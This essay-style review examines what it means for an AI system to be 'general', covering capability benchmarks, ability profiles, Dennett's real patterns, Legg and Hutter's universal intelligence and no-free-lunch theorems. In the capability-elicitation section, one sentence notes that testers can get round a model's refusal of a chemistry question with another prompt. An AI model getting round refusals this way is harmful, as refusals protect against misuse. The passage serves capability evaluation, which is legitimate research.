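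People who think generality rests on a few insights point to evolution. Humans became far better at science than chimpanzees in a relatively short time, which suggests that evolution did not have to add hundreds of unrelated mental tools. The human genome also holds only about 750 megabytes of information, and only part of that concerns the brain, so the brain's built-in design must be fairly compact. The comparison with chimpanzees is weaker evidence than it appears, because the last step may have been a small change to machinery that took far longer to evolve.

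Hanson based his argument on the history of innovation. Studies of economies and ecosystems find that the vast majority of innovation consists of small gains, and he saw no reason to expect AI software to be different. He asked anyone who disagreed to assemble a dataset of software projects and show that some AI programs brought unusually large and general gains. A related argument is that key insights have played a smaller part in the history of AI than content, meaning the knowledge that systems contain.

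If one or two unexpected insights are enough for AGI, a small team could find them and pull far ahead of everyone else, with a system that improves in many fields at once. If AGI needs many tools, we should expect many teams to contribute, leads to be modest, and breadth to build up gradually.

Large language models provide evidence for both sides. They can be read as supporting Yudkowsky, because developers trained one architecture on one task, predicting the next piece of text, and by making the models bigger got translation, summarising and programming from the same process. According to The Decoder, the DeepMind researcher Adam Brown defended a similar view against LeCun, arguing that a simple prediction rule, at massive scale, gives rise to complexity that people perceive as understanding. Even Kriuk, who doubts that scale alone will lead to AGI, grants that scale produced abilities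 that researchers had expected to need new architectures.

The models can be read as supporting Hanson, because they needed an enormous amount of content, in the form of human writing, and a long series of engineering improvements, rather than a small team with a secret. Kriuk counts hundreds of configuration choices in a single modern system, and says that building and running a leading model in 2026 takes orders of magnitude more people than worked on a narrow model in 2016.

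Both readings are partly right because the debate combined two claims, one of which could be true without the other. The simplicity of the training task supports the idea that a common learning process can produce many abilities. The number of people, improvements and competing companies counts against the prediction that one small team would get far ahead of its competitors. Gradual progress is not strong evidence against a common process because, as the wiki entry points out, people could discover everything important about intelligence early and then have to wait for computers fast enough to use it.

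A simple learning process can also produce a complicated system, possibly one with thousands of separate parts. The human genome is more like the program that trains a model than like the finished model, because the genome and the program both come before learning. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion learned numbers after training. At two bytes each, they fill 350 gigabytes, more than 400 times the size of the genome.

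### One compact mechanism or an ensemble

A later version of the dispute concerns the structure of the intelligent system. General intelligence is "compact" if a single process, not made up of narrower ones, works efficiently across real-world problems. It is an "ensemble" if it consists of many narrow problem-solvers joined together. An intermediate possibility is that a general process builds a new specialised solver for each kind of problem.

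These possibilities lead to different expectations about learning. If one compact process makes all the predictions, improving it should improve weather forecasts, diagnoses and insurance prices alike, as the mechanism view implies. A fixed ensemble would need a separate improvement for each, and it would do badly on problems its existing solvers can't handle. A system that builds its own solvers might learn a new field faster after an upgrade without becoming more accurate in the fields it already knows. Even with a compact process, some knowledge would not transfer between fields. Someone who studies chess learns a lot about particular arrangements of pieces, and very little of it is useful in Go.

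The human brain seems to develop specialised parts, rather than relying on a single general mechanism or starting with a fixed set of specialised ones. Damage to one region can leave an adult unable to recognise faces but still able to recognise most objects, and in very rare cases the reverse happens. Six-month-old babies can tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, but by nine months they have become better with human faces and worse with monkeys'. These findings count against one process that handles all vision equally well. But in people born blind, the region normally used for vision can take on other tasks, such as reading Braille, so some of the specialisation must come from a more flexible process of development.

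Language models can be interpreted in the same two ways. Goldfeder and colleagues point to models that send each query to a specialised subset of their parameters, and conclude that the models' apparent generality depends on internal specialisation. But the same training process creates both the subsets and the rule for choosing among them, so the design fits an intermediate structure at least as well as a fixed ensemble.

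Some researchers hope to find a compact principle behind good learning rather than a compact machine. Bennett proposes choosing the least specific hypothesis that meets the requirements, rather than the simplest, as is usually advised. In experiments on binary arithmetic, this improved the rate of generalisation by 110 to 500 per cent. The effect is large, but binary arithmetic is unusually tidy, so the result is weak evidence about whether the principle would be enough for law or plumbing.

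### Whether people are a model of generality

These definitions take human intelligence as the main example of general intelligence. In February 2026, Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, argued that it is a bad example because people are specialists too. They say humans are called general because an educated adult can do a wide range of things and because humanity as a whole can train its members for anything from medicine to plumbing. They think both reasons are circular, since people define generality by what humans can do and then use humans as the model of it.

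LeCun had made the point more bluntly on a podcast. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025) quotes him as saying that human generality is an illusion, because people are general only over the problems they can imagine. A claim about problems people can't imagine is hard to test, but Chollet gives examples that are easy to imagine. People shown a few points on a map quickly find a route through them that is close to the shortest, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes next to the farthest remaining point. People are also very good at fitting flat shapes together, much worse at it in three dimensions, and effectively unable to do it in four. These are better examples than chess, LeCun's favourite, because they show human skill dropping sharply after a small change to the problem.

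Goldfeder and colleagues then reject most existing definitions of AGI. They argue that definitions limited to human tasks or paid work are inconsistent, because what they define as general is not general. No system could meet a definition that covers every computable task, because a finite system can't be good at all of them. They also consider Chollet's description of human intelligence as general only "in a limited sense" a contradiction in terms.

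It is a contradiction only if "general" means "universal", and Hassabis had already denied that it does in his reply to LeCun in December 2025. The Decoder reports that he accepted that Magnus Carlsen's chess is not strictly optimal, but found it more remarkable that people invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Chollet makes a similar comparison with the human body, which evolved for running on the savannah and can also climb Everest and swim the Channel, but could not survive on Venus. Ordinary usage also treats "general" as less than universal, since a general store sells many kinds of goods but not every kind.

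According to Fast Company, others told LeCun that people are still generalists compared with a calculator. This reply supports calling people general, since they can have limits without being narrow. But much of the objection still holds, because humans have a particular set of abilities, and an AI built to match them would have the same arbitrary limits.

Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any human task and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how fast it learns. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition, but speed alone doesn't account for what the system already knew. A program that had studied thousands of chess variants might master another in seconds, yet it would score low under Chollet's formula. Goldfeder and colleagues also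 leave "useful" undefined, so someone must still decide which tasks count.

They add that a specialist, such as the protein-folding system AlphaFold, will usually beat a generalist with the same resources. Training a model on several tasks together can make it worse at each when the tasks compete for the same internal capacity. This is a reason to build specialists for some jobs, but a system can be general without being the best at any one task.

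### Telling a mechanism from a long list of skills

Suppose a chatbot reads the rules of a board game invented last week and plays it well. It may have a general way of learning games, or its training may have included so many games that the new one is mostly a blend of three old ones. Kriuk warns that broad enough training can simulate learning in this way.

Chollet proposes testing systems on tasks that neither they nor their developers have seen, so that an engineer can't solve the problem in advance and store the answer in the program. But a new task can still closely resemble thousands of familiar ones, and it becomes harder to find one that doesn't as training gets broader.

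A test with enough possible answers can rule out the possibility that a system has memorized them all. For example, a test might require plans of ten steps, with 100 options at each step and a different correct plan for every problem. There are 100¹⁰, or a hundred billion billion, possible plans, far too many for any system to have stored individually. A system that succeeds on a random sample of these problems must be building plans from reusable parts. However, its success would not show whether it has one planning process or combines thirty.

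Kriuk suggests looking at who does the adapting. On this account a system is narrow if a person has to change it from outside whenever its circumstances change, which makes today's chatbots mostly narrow, because people have to prompt, tune and retrain them. Kriuk's "adaptivity index" is

(1 − h / h_max) × ρ,

where h is the number of settings people must choose for the system, h_max is the number for a specialised system tuned by hand, and ρ is the system's performance relative to that specialist. A system that needs 10 settings where the specialist needs 50, and performs 90 per cent as well, scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. But a bundle of ready-made programs with no settings at all, each as good as the specialist, would score a perfect 1 without ever learning anything. Kriuk's definition separately requires the system to work out what each task needs, which the index does not measure.

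Philosophical criteria have the same problem. Wang and Ji (2025), in *AGI as Second Being*, call breadth without depth an imitation of intelligence. For depth, they require a system to create new categories, reconcile conflicting ideas by giving reasons, and explain how its views have changed over time. A tester would have to check each of these with tasks, adding three more items to a list of capabilities.

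A record of how the system learned is more informative than its final score. If two systems play the new game equally well, but one needed five practice games and the other needed five million, tests of their present skill would miss that difference. But thirty separate mechanisms that each learn quickly could together produce a record that looks just like that of a single mechanism. Intervening on the system itself is a better way to tell whether it has one mechanism or many.

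## Generality as a summary of behaviour that is only partly observed

Nobody can watch everything that a modern AI system might do. If people could send a chatbot only 20-word requests, using a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there would still be 10⁶⁰ possible strings of words, and its answer to any one of them may vary from one attempt to the next. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, accept that nobody can assess a general-purpose model on the complete set of tasks to which people might apply it. (More effort would not entirely close the gap, since some questions about what a program does on all possible inputs are undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer them for every program.)

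According to the summary view, people need the word "general" because they never have a complete record of a system's behaviour. Someone who calls a system general has seen it do well on a few thousand tasks of many kinds and expects it to do well on others. "Bergen is rainy" works in much the same way. It is true and useful to anyone packing a suitcase, but someone who already knew the rainfall for every day, past and future, would learn nothing from it. In its strongest form, the view holds that "general" likewise adds nothing to a complete record of behaviour.

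On this view, sensible people can disagree about the same system because they have seen different samples of its behaviour. The view also allows for exceptions, just as a dry week in Bergen does not refute the claim that its climate is wet. But the value of a summary depends on the quality of its sample and the accuracy of its forecasts.

### Subtracting the list

In the subtraction test in *Is Generality Just a Bag of Capabilities?*, we cross out every capability on the list and see what is left of AGI. The test has a more demanding form, in which we suppose we had all those capabilities in separate narrow models and consider whether we would have lost anything.

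One answer is that we would lose adaptability, or the transfer of learning between fields. The essay adds both to the list as further capabilities. Another answer is that a single system needs fewer resources because it learns shared material only once, but this depends on the resources each approach requires, and specialised models are often more efficient. A third is that we cannot foresee every problem, so we need something flexible. The essay argues that flexibility may not require generality, because bacteria are the most adaptable organisms we know but not the most general.

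Putting adaptability on the list is a bit of a cheat. "Translate Welsh" names a task, but "learn whatever comes up that is not on this list" covers everything the list leaves out, so subtracting it subtracts generality under another name. If we leave it off, the collection of narrow models does lack something, and its owners will notice when a new disease or a new tax appears. So after we subtract the listed capabilities, a claim about unlisted tasks remains. People who hold the summary view can accept this, because they think calling a system "general" is a forecast about unlisted tasks.

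The value of a system's unobserved behaviour depends on how far its skills extend. The essay compares a system with 1,000 isolated skills to one with 100 skills that each reach slightly unfamiliar domains. The result depends mainly on whether the second system can chain its successes, using one domain to master a neighbouring one and then using that to reach another further away. Suppose each of the 100 skills opens up only five new tasks. The system can then do 600 tasks, which is fewer than 1,000. If each of those new tasks opens up another five, the total is 3,100. But chains can break, and if every step succeeds 80 per cent of the time, only about 11 per cent of ten-step chains reach the end. Larger models might therefore become much broader without getting any better at chaining, and an average score on familiar tasks would not reveal the difference.

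### Whether a summary can be real

Generality can be a summary without being less real than a property such as mass. Philosophers have debated a similar question about beliefs. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which are abstract points that help people predict how objects move. He contrasted these with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost, which is just as precisely defined but useless. An average over an arbitrary set of benchmarks could be like either one, and we can find out by testing whether it predicts anything.

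Dennett made the idea more exact with pictures of 900 black or white dots. Describing such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars with a few stray marks, a shorter message can describe the bars and list the exceptions. By Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anyone has found that description.

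A record of passes and failures on 900 tasks works the same way. If a system passes all but nine, "everything except these nine" takes roughly 100 bits, about ten for each exception. If it passes half of them in no discernible order, no description will be much shorter than the full record. The word "general" can therefore describe a real pattern that has exceptions. But "fails everything except arithmetic" is just as short, so a calculator's record contains an equally real pattern. Compression shows that a summary fits the record, but judging whether the summary describes breadth requires looking at the tasks themselves.

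More than one summary of the same data can be good. Dennett imagined two people, Jones and Brown, betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, and uses a more complicated pattern with an error rate of 5 per cent. Both get rich, and Jones may do as well as Brown because his bets take less work. A company that chooses a model by its average score is betting like Jones, which can be reasonable if errors do little harm.

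The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in behaviour also exists, in a cleaner form, in the structures of the brain. People who hold the mechanism view ask for something similar when they look for one process behind an AI system's many abilities. Dennett replied that visible order can arise from the combined effect of many small details, with no single orderly process behind it. If he is right, a summary can predict behaviour well whether or not one mechanism produces the behaviour, so its success is weak evidence for either side.

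Critics think Dennett's criterion is too generous, since there are infinitely many ways to divide a set of data into pattern and noise. Someone who tries enough descriptions of 900 test results will find one that fits by luck. A sensible safeguard is to require a summary to predict results that nobody used to build it.

The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed a stricter standard for what counts as a kind, such as a biological species. Members of a species share a cluster of properties, none of them essential, and causes such as interbreeding and common ancestry keep the cluster together. By this standard, generality would be more than a convenient label if reading, planning and programming regularly occurred together in AI systems and one or more processes kept them together. Because it allows for many processes as well as one, Boyd's account falls between the summary view and the mechanism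 view.

Whether the hidden cause has to exist also matters in psychology, where researchers use statistical models to infer unobserved quantities, called latent variables, from test scores. Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued in 2003 that using a model in which such a variable causes the scores commits a researcher to the variable's existence. An index such as socioeconomic status, by contrast, combines income, education and occupation, and can be useful without being a separate cause of them. If "general" is an index of this kind, it can help to predict that a system will pass a law exam, but it cannot explain why the system passed, just as high socioeconomic status cannot explain the high salary that is part of it.

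Borsboom and his co-authors also warned that a variable can account for differences between people without corresponding to anything inside any one person. By the same reasoning, a single number could account for most differences between AI models even if every model contained hundreds of separate mechanisms.

Dhar and colleagues propose dropping "intelligence" and keeping "generality", which they define as an index of expected performance over a range of tasks, with no hidden trait behind it. Part of their evidence is that models' scores on the ARC puzzles follow a different trend from their scores on LMArena, a site where people vote for the answers they prefer. This difference is a good reason not to treat either score as a measure of every capability. It is weaker evidence against a hidden trait, because voters also respond to tone and formatting, and two imperfect measures of the same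 trait can disagree.

### What a clean test record can establish

Suppose a tester draws 300 tasks at random and a system passes all of them. If the system's true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 0.05 when p is 0.0099, or about 1 per cent. A system that failed more often than that would pass all 300 tasks less than one time in twenty, so the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. For n tasks with no failures, this upper limit is approximately 3/n.

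This result is useful, but it doesn't show that the system never fails. A failure rate just under 1 per cent would mean nearly 10,000 failures in a million uses. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

The same arithmetic applies to claims that a system cannot do something. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) notes that if a model fails all 128 attempts at a task, the upper bound on its success rate is about 3/128, or 2.3 per cent. If a company's users made a million attempts, thousands could still succeed.

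The bound covers only tasks drawn from the same population as the sample. Answering 300 questions from British bank customers without a failure gives no bound for Brazilian customers, or for British customers after a change in the law. Even within that population, a test can easily miss a small cluster of failures. If a system fails every question of a type that makes up 0.5 per cent of the total, a random sample of 300 has a 22 per cent chance of containing none of them.

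An average score can hide a cluster of errors. Suppose two systems each answer 99 per cent of 10,000 pharmacy questions correctly. The first system's 100 errors are scattered over all the drugs and patients, while the second gets all 100 questions about doses for newborn babies wrong. A high-street chemist might reasonably have no preference between them, but a maternity ward that used the second would get a wrong answer every time it asked about a newborn's dose.

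Two systems can also have the same average score when one lacks certain abilities and the other is unreliable. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes these cases with a hand-made example of ten tasks and four attempts at each. One version of a model solves six tasks on every attempt and never solves the other four. Another version solves nine tasks at least once, but none on all four attempts. If the second version succeeds three times on six of those tasks and twice on the other three, both versions succeed on 24 of 40 attempts. A user who can check the answers and try again would prefer the second version, while a user who gets only one attempt and needs to know in advance which tasks are safe would prefer the first.

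Dhar and colleagues give a related reason for looking beyond the mean. A system that fails only on trivial tasks can have the same average as one that fails only on the hardest. They therefore plot success against difficulty and propose to measure generality by 1/S, where S is the spread of the successes along the difficulty scale. The plot is a good idea, but the formula has a serious flaw. For a system that succeeds at everything up to difficulty c and at nothing harder, S² equals c³/12. A system that reaches difficulty 2 therefore gets a generality of 1.22, while one that reaches difficulty 5 gets only 0.31. The weaker system scores about four times as high, although the stronger one can do everything the weaker one can.

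### When a failed test does not show a missing capability

These calculations take each pass or failure at face value. But the same model can fail a task in one test and pass it in another because the testers set the model up differently, so the results partly reflect the set-up.

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, use the example of Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. In a dark room he may get them wrong, but he hasn't lost his ability. A language model's performance similarly depends on conditions such as the wording of the prompt, how software divides text into pieces before the model processes it, and the rule for choosing each word of the output. In one experiment they cite, changing how text was divided significantly improved language models' performance on Chollet's original ARC puzzles. More recently, GPT-6 Astra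 scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with software that preserved its reasoning.

Reliable success under some conditions does not show that a model has a capability. If a user tells a model to reply "57" to any question and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the correct answer does not show that the model can add. Kevin might similarly have memorised the labels of the vases in the test. Harding and Sharadin therefore propose that a model has a capability to do something if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". The quotation marks are theirs, and they do not assume that models have intentions. On this account, a model that refuses to answer a chemistry question may still be capable of answering it, as testers discover when another prompt gets round the refusal.

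How reliably a system must succeed depends on the use. Harding and Sharadin note that for harmful behaviour, such as producing hate speech, a single success may be enough to cause concern. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) applies a low threshold more generally, counting a question as within a model's capability if the chance of a correct answer on one attempt exceeds a value typically set between 0.1 and 1 per cent. With a chance of p per attempt, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that is right one time in ten therefore has an 88 per cent chance of giving at least one correct answer in 20 attempts. Such a low threshold makes sense in mathematics, where a computer can check each proof and discard the bad ones, but little sense for legal advice to someone who cannot tell which of the 20 answers is correct.

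A weakness of Harding and Sharadin's account is that anyone who wants to defend a model can blame each failure on the prompt, and no finite set of prompts will rule that out. In practice, a claim about capability or generality has to specify the conditions, including the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts. Being general under the best conditions anyone has found is different from being general for an ordinary user typing ordinary questions, and the evidence may support only one of these claims.

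### Ability profiles

A summary can be more detailed than a single average without listing every behaviour. Zhou and colleagues developed one such summary, first released as a preprint in March 2025 and published in *Nature* in April 2026. They rate how much each test question demands of various abilities, then estimate the level of demand a model can meet for each ability.

They began by writing 18 scales. Eleven are for cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, five are for fields of knowledge, and two are for how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more", with a written description and three sample questions for every level. In a well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. The question of where Sally will look for it might rate 4 for understanding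 other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. They also measured how hard it is to get each answer by guessing.

The language model GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample of them, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people. Zhou and colleagues gave the questions to 15 language models and, for each scale, plotted a model's success rate against the level of demand. To keep other demands from interfering, they counted a question at a given level only if none of its other demands was higher. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the results and defined the model's ability as the level at which it would succeed half the time.

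Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an estimated ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences. It answered 62 per cent of the relevant questions correctly. If a tester added 500 copies of each of the hardest questions, its average score would fall below 40 per cent, but its estimated ability would still be 4.3. Zhou and colleagues conclude that ability, unlike performance, does not depend on the distribution of tasks.

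The example does not show that generality is independent of the choice of tasks. Copying a question cannot change the success rate at its level, so the curve stays where it was. Replacing the hardest questions with different ones of the same rated level would be a stricter test, since a model may do better on chemistry than on geology. The method does remove an important dependence on the mix of easy and hard questions, but people still have to choose the scales and the questions.

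Predictions about single questions provide better evidence. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical program to predict success or failure from the demand ratings. They measured how often the program would give a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question that the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would achieve 0.50, and so would using the model's average score, which is the same for every question. The demand ratings achieved 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of the training data, and 0.75 when whole benchmarks were left out. A language model they trained to make the same predictions from the question text also achieved 0.84 on familiar tasks, but only 0.79 on new tasks and much lower on new benchmarks.

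So a short description of a model can help predict how it will do on tasks nobody has given it, as the summary view requires. The fall to 0.75 also shows that some of the description's success depended on familiar material. The fall was steeper for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall partly to a shortage of very hard questions. The strongest model tested, OpenAI's o1, got 84 per cent of the whole collection right, and models have become far stronger since.

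The profiles also show why one number can mislead. Larger models gained mostly on the knowledge scales, while reasoning models gained in logic, mathematics and picking out relevant information. Reasoning models also improved at understanding other minds, though only about 300 questions tested this. Two developers could therefore raise the same average by improving quite different abilities. The profiles help with the dispute over whether AI can reason, too. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), people have reached contradictory answers because their tests demanded very different levels of the same abilities.

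Many tests do not require the abilities named in their titles or descriptions. The ADeLe Team checked 14 benchmarks and found that nine measured none of the abilities their designers claimed. An average over such benchmarks may be accurate as a score but summarise different abilities from the ones it is said to cover.

This doesn't establish that models have exactly 18 abilities. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the scales predicted success about as well as the full set, and the ADeLe Team reports that the initial choice of scales matters little if researchers then check which ones predict well. In Dennett's terms, people using different descriptions of the same behaviour can all win their bets about it. A profile is good evidence of a pattern in what models do, but it doesn't show how many mechanisms produce that pattern.

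### Capability has no natural scale

A summary that predicts well may still not have meaningful units. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that this undermines many statements about the size or speed of AI progress. On a thermometer, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as from 20 to 30. On a maths test, going from four correct answers to six may take a week's revision or a year's study, depending on the questions. Someone who gets six right is also not 50 per cent better at maths than someone who gets four.

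One popular alternative is the time horizon, devised by the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which a model succeeds half the time. Minutes are proper units, but we can't tell from the data whether to measure capability in minutes or in doublings of them. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If we count minutes, this one update was a bigger advance than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. If we count doublings, it was an advance of 1.3 doublings, compared with about eight to get from one minute to 293.

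Statistical models that combine many benchmarks have a similar problem, because they need a formula to convert differences in test scores into differences in capability. Under the usual S-shaped formula, rising from 27 to 50 per cent on a test is a gain of one unit, and rising from 50 to 88 per cent is a gain of two. Under a straight-line formula, the second gain would be only about 1.7 times the first. The essay reports that for one such index, an S-shaped formula and a straight line with its ends cut off fitted the benchmark data almost equally well. The size of a unit therefore depends largely on which formula is chosen.

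The objection also applies to ability profiles. Zhou and colleagues describe their abilities as lying on a ratio scale, on which a score of 4 would mean twice as much ability as a score of 2. But their written descriptions mainly rank the levels, and there is no obvious reason why the step from 1 to 2 should equal the step from 4 to 5. The existing questions also stop at "5 or more", so the researchers assumed a success rate of zero at level 20 and gave that point half the weight in fitting each curve. This is a practical way to constrain the curves, but strong models' scores above 5 partly depend on where the researchers placed that point.

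Ranking systems by generality is much safer than measuring how general each one is. If one system does better than another on nearly every test, it is probably more capable, whatever the units. Sometimes people can also rank the gaps. The essay's example is that Iceland is more democratic than the United States, which is more democratic than North Korea, and that the second gap is much larger than the first, although democracy has no natural unit. Such comparisons are enough to say that today's language models are much more general than a chess program, but not that one model is twice as general as another or that generality is growing exponentially.

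The lack of a scale does not show that there is nothing to measure. Early mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed because neither liquid expands perfectly evenly as it warms. Scientists developed a proper temperature scale by improving their instruments and their theory together. The essay gives two reasons for caution about expecting the same for AI. The thermometers disagreed only slightly, while measures of AI can differ so much that one shows steady progress and another shows explosive growth. Thermometer makers could also calibrate their instruments against the freezing and boiling points of water, but AI has few such fixed points because people keep designing new benchmarks to suit the latest models.

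## What mathematical theory shows about generality

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define a measure of intelligence that would cover every possible task, and so would not depend on anyone's choice of benchmark. Mathematicians have since worked out how much such a measure still depends on people's choices.

### An average over every computable environment

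Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(e)) × V(e, π),

summed over all the environments e in a set E. The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- e is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. A game of chess is one example.
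- E contains every environment that a computer program can describe, provided that its total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(e, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(e) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, when a chosen "reference machine" runs the program.

Υ, the agent's universal intelligence, is therefore a weighted sum of scores, much like an average benchmark score. Each additional bit of program length halves an environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one millionth.

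Legg and Hutter cannot give all environments the same weight, because there are infinitely many. They give simpler ones more weight by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. On an intelligence test, for example, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth is 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence over many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. Preferring simple explanations works well only if the world contains plenty of simple patterns.

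The formula ranks some familiar systems sensibly. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A very basic learner scores higher because many environments contain some regularity that it can exploit. It keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, and it usually repeats whatever has brought the most reward.

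Legg and Hutter deliberately ignore how an agent works inside. A huge table of stored answers would count as highly intelligent if it earned enough reward, so their formula belongs with the breadth view. They also set no limit on computing power. No computer could run AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, and no program can calculate K exactly.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments of at most 100 bits almost completely determine the score, although nearly all environments are more complex. The formula does favour simple environments, but "almost completely" is probably too strong. A single environment of 100 bits has a tiny weight, about 10⁻³⁰, but each extra bit allows up to twice as many environments, so the combined weight of all environments of a given complexity falls much more slowly than the weight of a single one.

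### How the reference machine changes the ranking

The length of an environment's shortest description, K, may be small on one reference machine and large on another. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine can change which of two agents scores higher, but they expected the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. Any universal machine can run another's programs through a translation program, so switching machines changes K by no more than the translator's length. But K is in the exponent of each environment's weight, so a 100-bit translator could change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

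Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that an unlucky choice of reference machine can completely overturn the ranking of agents. For example, an environment could have two buttons and give an agent the maximum reward for ever if it presses the left one first, but nothing for ever if it presses the right one first. Some reference machines give this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight. On such a machine, every agent that starts with the left button scores above 0.999 and every agent that starts with the right scores below 0.001, whatever else they can do.

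AIXI, which has the top score on its own machine, can therefore score almost nothing on another. Conversely, for any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some machine gives it nearly the highest score. The proof uses an environment that behaves normally as long as an agent acts as the favoured agent would, and gives no more reward once it acts differently.

A small change is enough to rig a machine in this way. Adding ten bits to every ordinary program cuts the weight of every ordinary environment by a factor of 1,024, which leaves nearly all the weight on the environment with the two buttons. Requiring short translators between machines therefore gives little protection against such rigging, and someone would still have to choose the machine to compare the others with.

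The effect is much milder for systems that only predict. A predictor that starts with a bad machine makes a limited number of extra mistakes and then recovers. An agent may never recover, because one action can cut it off from all later reward, or it may never try the actions that would correct its beliefs.

Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, and rankings based on two ordinary programming languages might well put most agents in the same order. But Leike and Hutter knew of no satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One researcher had looked for a stable set of probabilities over machines, based on how easily each simulates the others, and found that none exists. Legg and Hutter's formula replaces the choice of tasks with a choice of machine, which is harder to make sensibly because few people have any intuition about it.

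### No free lunch

If we count every possible problem equally instead of choosing weights, no learner is better than any other.

Suppose a learner knows that the first three of four mushrooms are edible and has to predict whether the fourth is. If every way of labelling the four mushrooms as edible or poisonous is equally likely, the fourth is as likely to be poisonous as edible, so every learner has a 50 per cent chance of being right. The same argument works for any number of mushrooms. This is a simple case of the "no free lunch" theorems, which establish that all learning methods perform equally well on unseen cases when we average over all possible problems.

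*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) illustrates the theorems, which Wolpert first proved in the 1990s, by comparing two scientists. Both test the same learning methods on data they have set aside. One then adopts the method that did best, and the other adopts the one that did worst. The second scientist does just as well as the first when results are averaged over all possible problems.

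Majumdar uses these theorems to reject any definition of AGI as a system that can learn everything. The usual reply is that real problems are not a random selection from all possible ones. Legg and Hutter also take this view, since they do not weight all problems equally.

Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all search methods perform equally across a finite set of equally likely problems if and only if shuffling any problem's values among the possible answers always produces a problem that is also in the set. Walking uphill is a fairly good way to find the highest point in the Alps because neighbouring points have similar heights. For all methods to perform equally, every scrambled version of the Alps, with each square metre moved to a random place, would have to be as likely as the real one. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the problems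 people face in practice are unlikely to meet this condition.

There is also direct evidence that real data are unusually orderly. The chance that a random string of bits can be produced by a program at least 20 bits shorter is no more than about one in 500,000. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, found that real datasets compress far more than random ones. They also rearranged tables of data, including records of airline delays, into the shape of pictures and trained networks designed for images on them. Although the tables looked nothing like photographs, the networks learned well enough to allow a proof of useful limits on their error for new cases. Language models also favoured simple sequences of numbers, even before training.

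Wolpert warns that showing real problems are orderly isn't enough, because a learner could be built for the wrong kind of order. A method's performance depends on how well its built-in assumptions match the problems it meets. Goldblum and colleagues address part of this concern by finding that the networks, like the data, are biased toward simplicity. Their evidence comes from datasets that people chose to collect, which may be more orderly than the world in general. But it explains well how one learner can succeed in many fields without being able to learn everything. Such a learner is general in a world like ours, but would do no better than chance in a world without patterns.

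### AGI as a relation

Instead of looking for one correct set of weights, Majumdar includes the weights in the definition and writes

AGI(A | 𝒯, μ, Π, B).

In Majumdar's weighted average, A is the system, μ the task weights, Π the scoring rule and B the resource budget. 𝒯 is the family of permitted tasks. In this framework, "A is an AGI" is incomplete unless it also specifies μ, Π, B and 𝒯.

A system has to satisfy nine conditions, which Majumdar calls axioms. The breadth axiom is

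P(Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where τ is a task drawn at random according to μ, θ is a pass mark and δ is the failure rate that we are willing to tolerate. If θ is 0.7 and δ is 0.05, the system must score at least 0.7 on tasks that carry at least 95 per cent of the weight.

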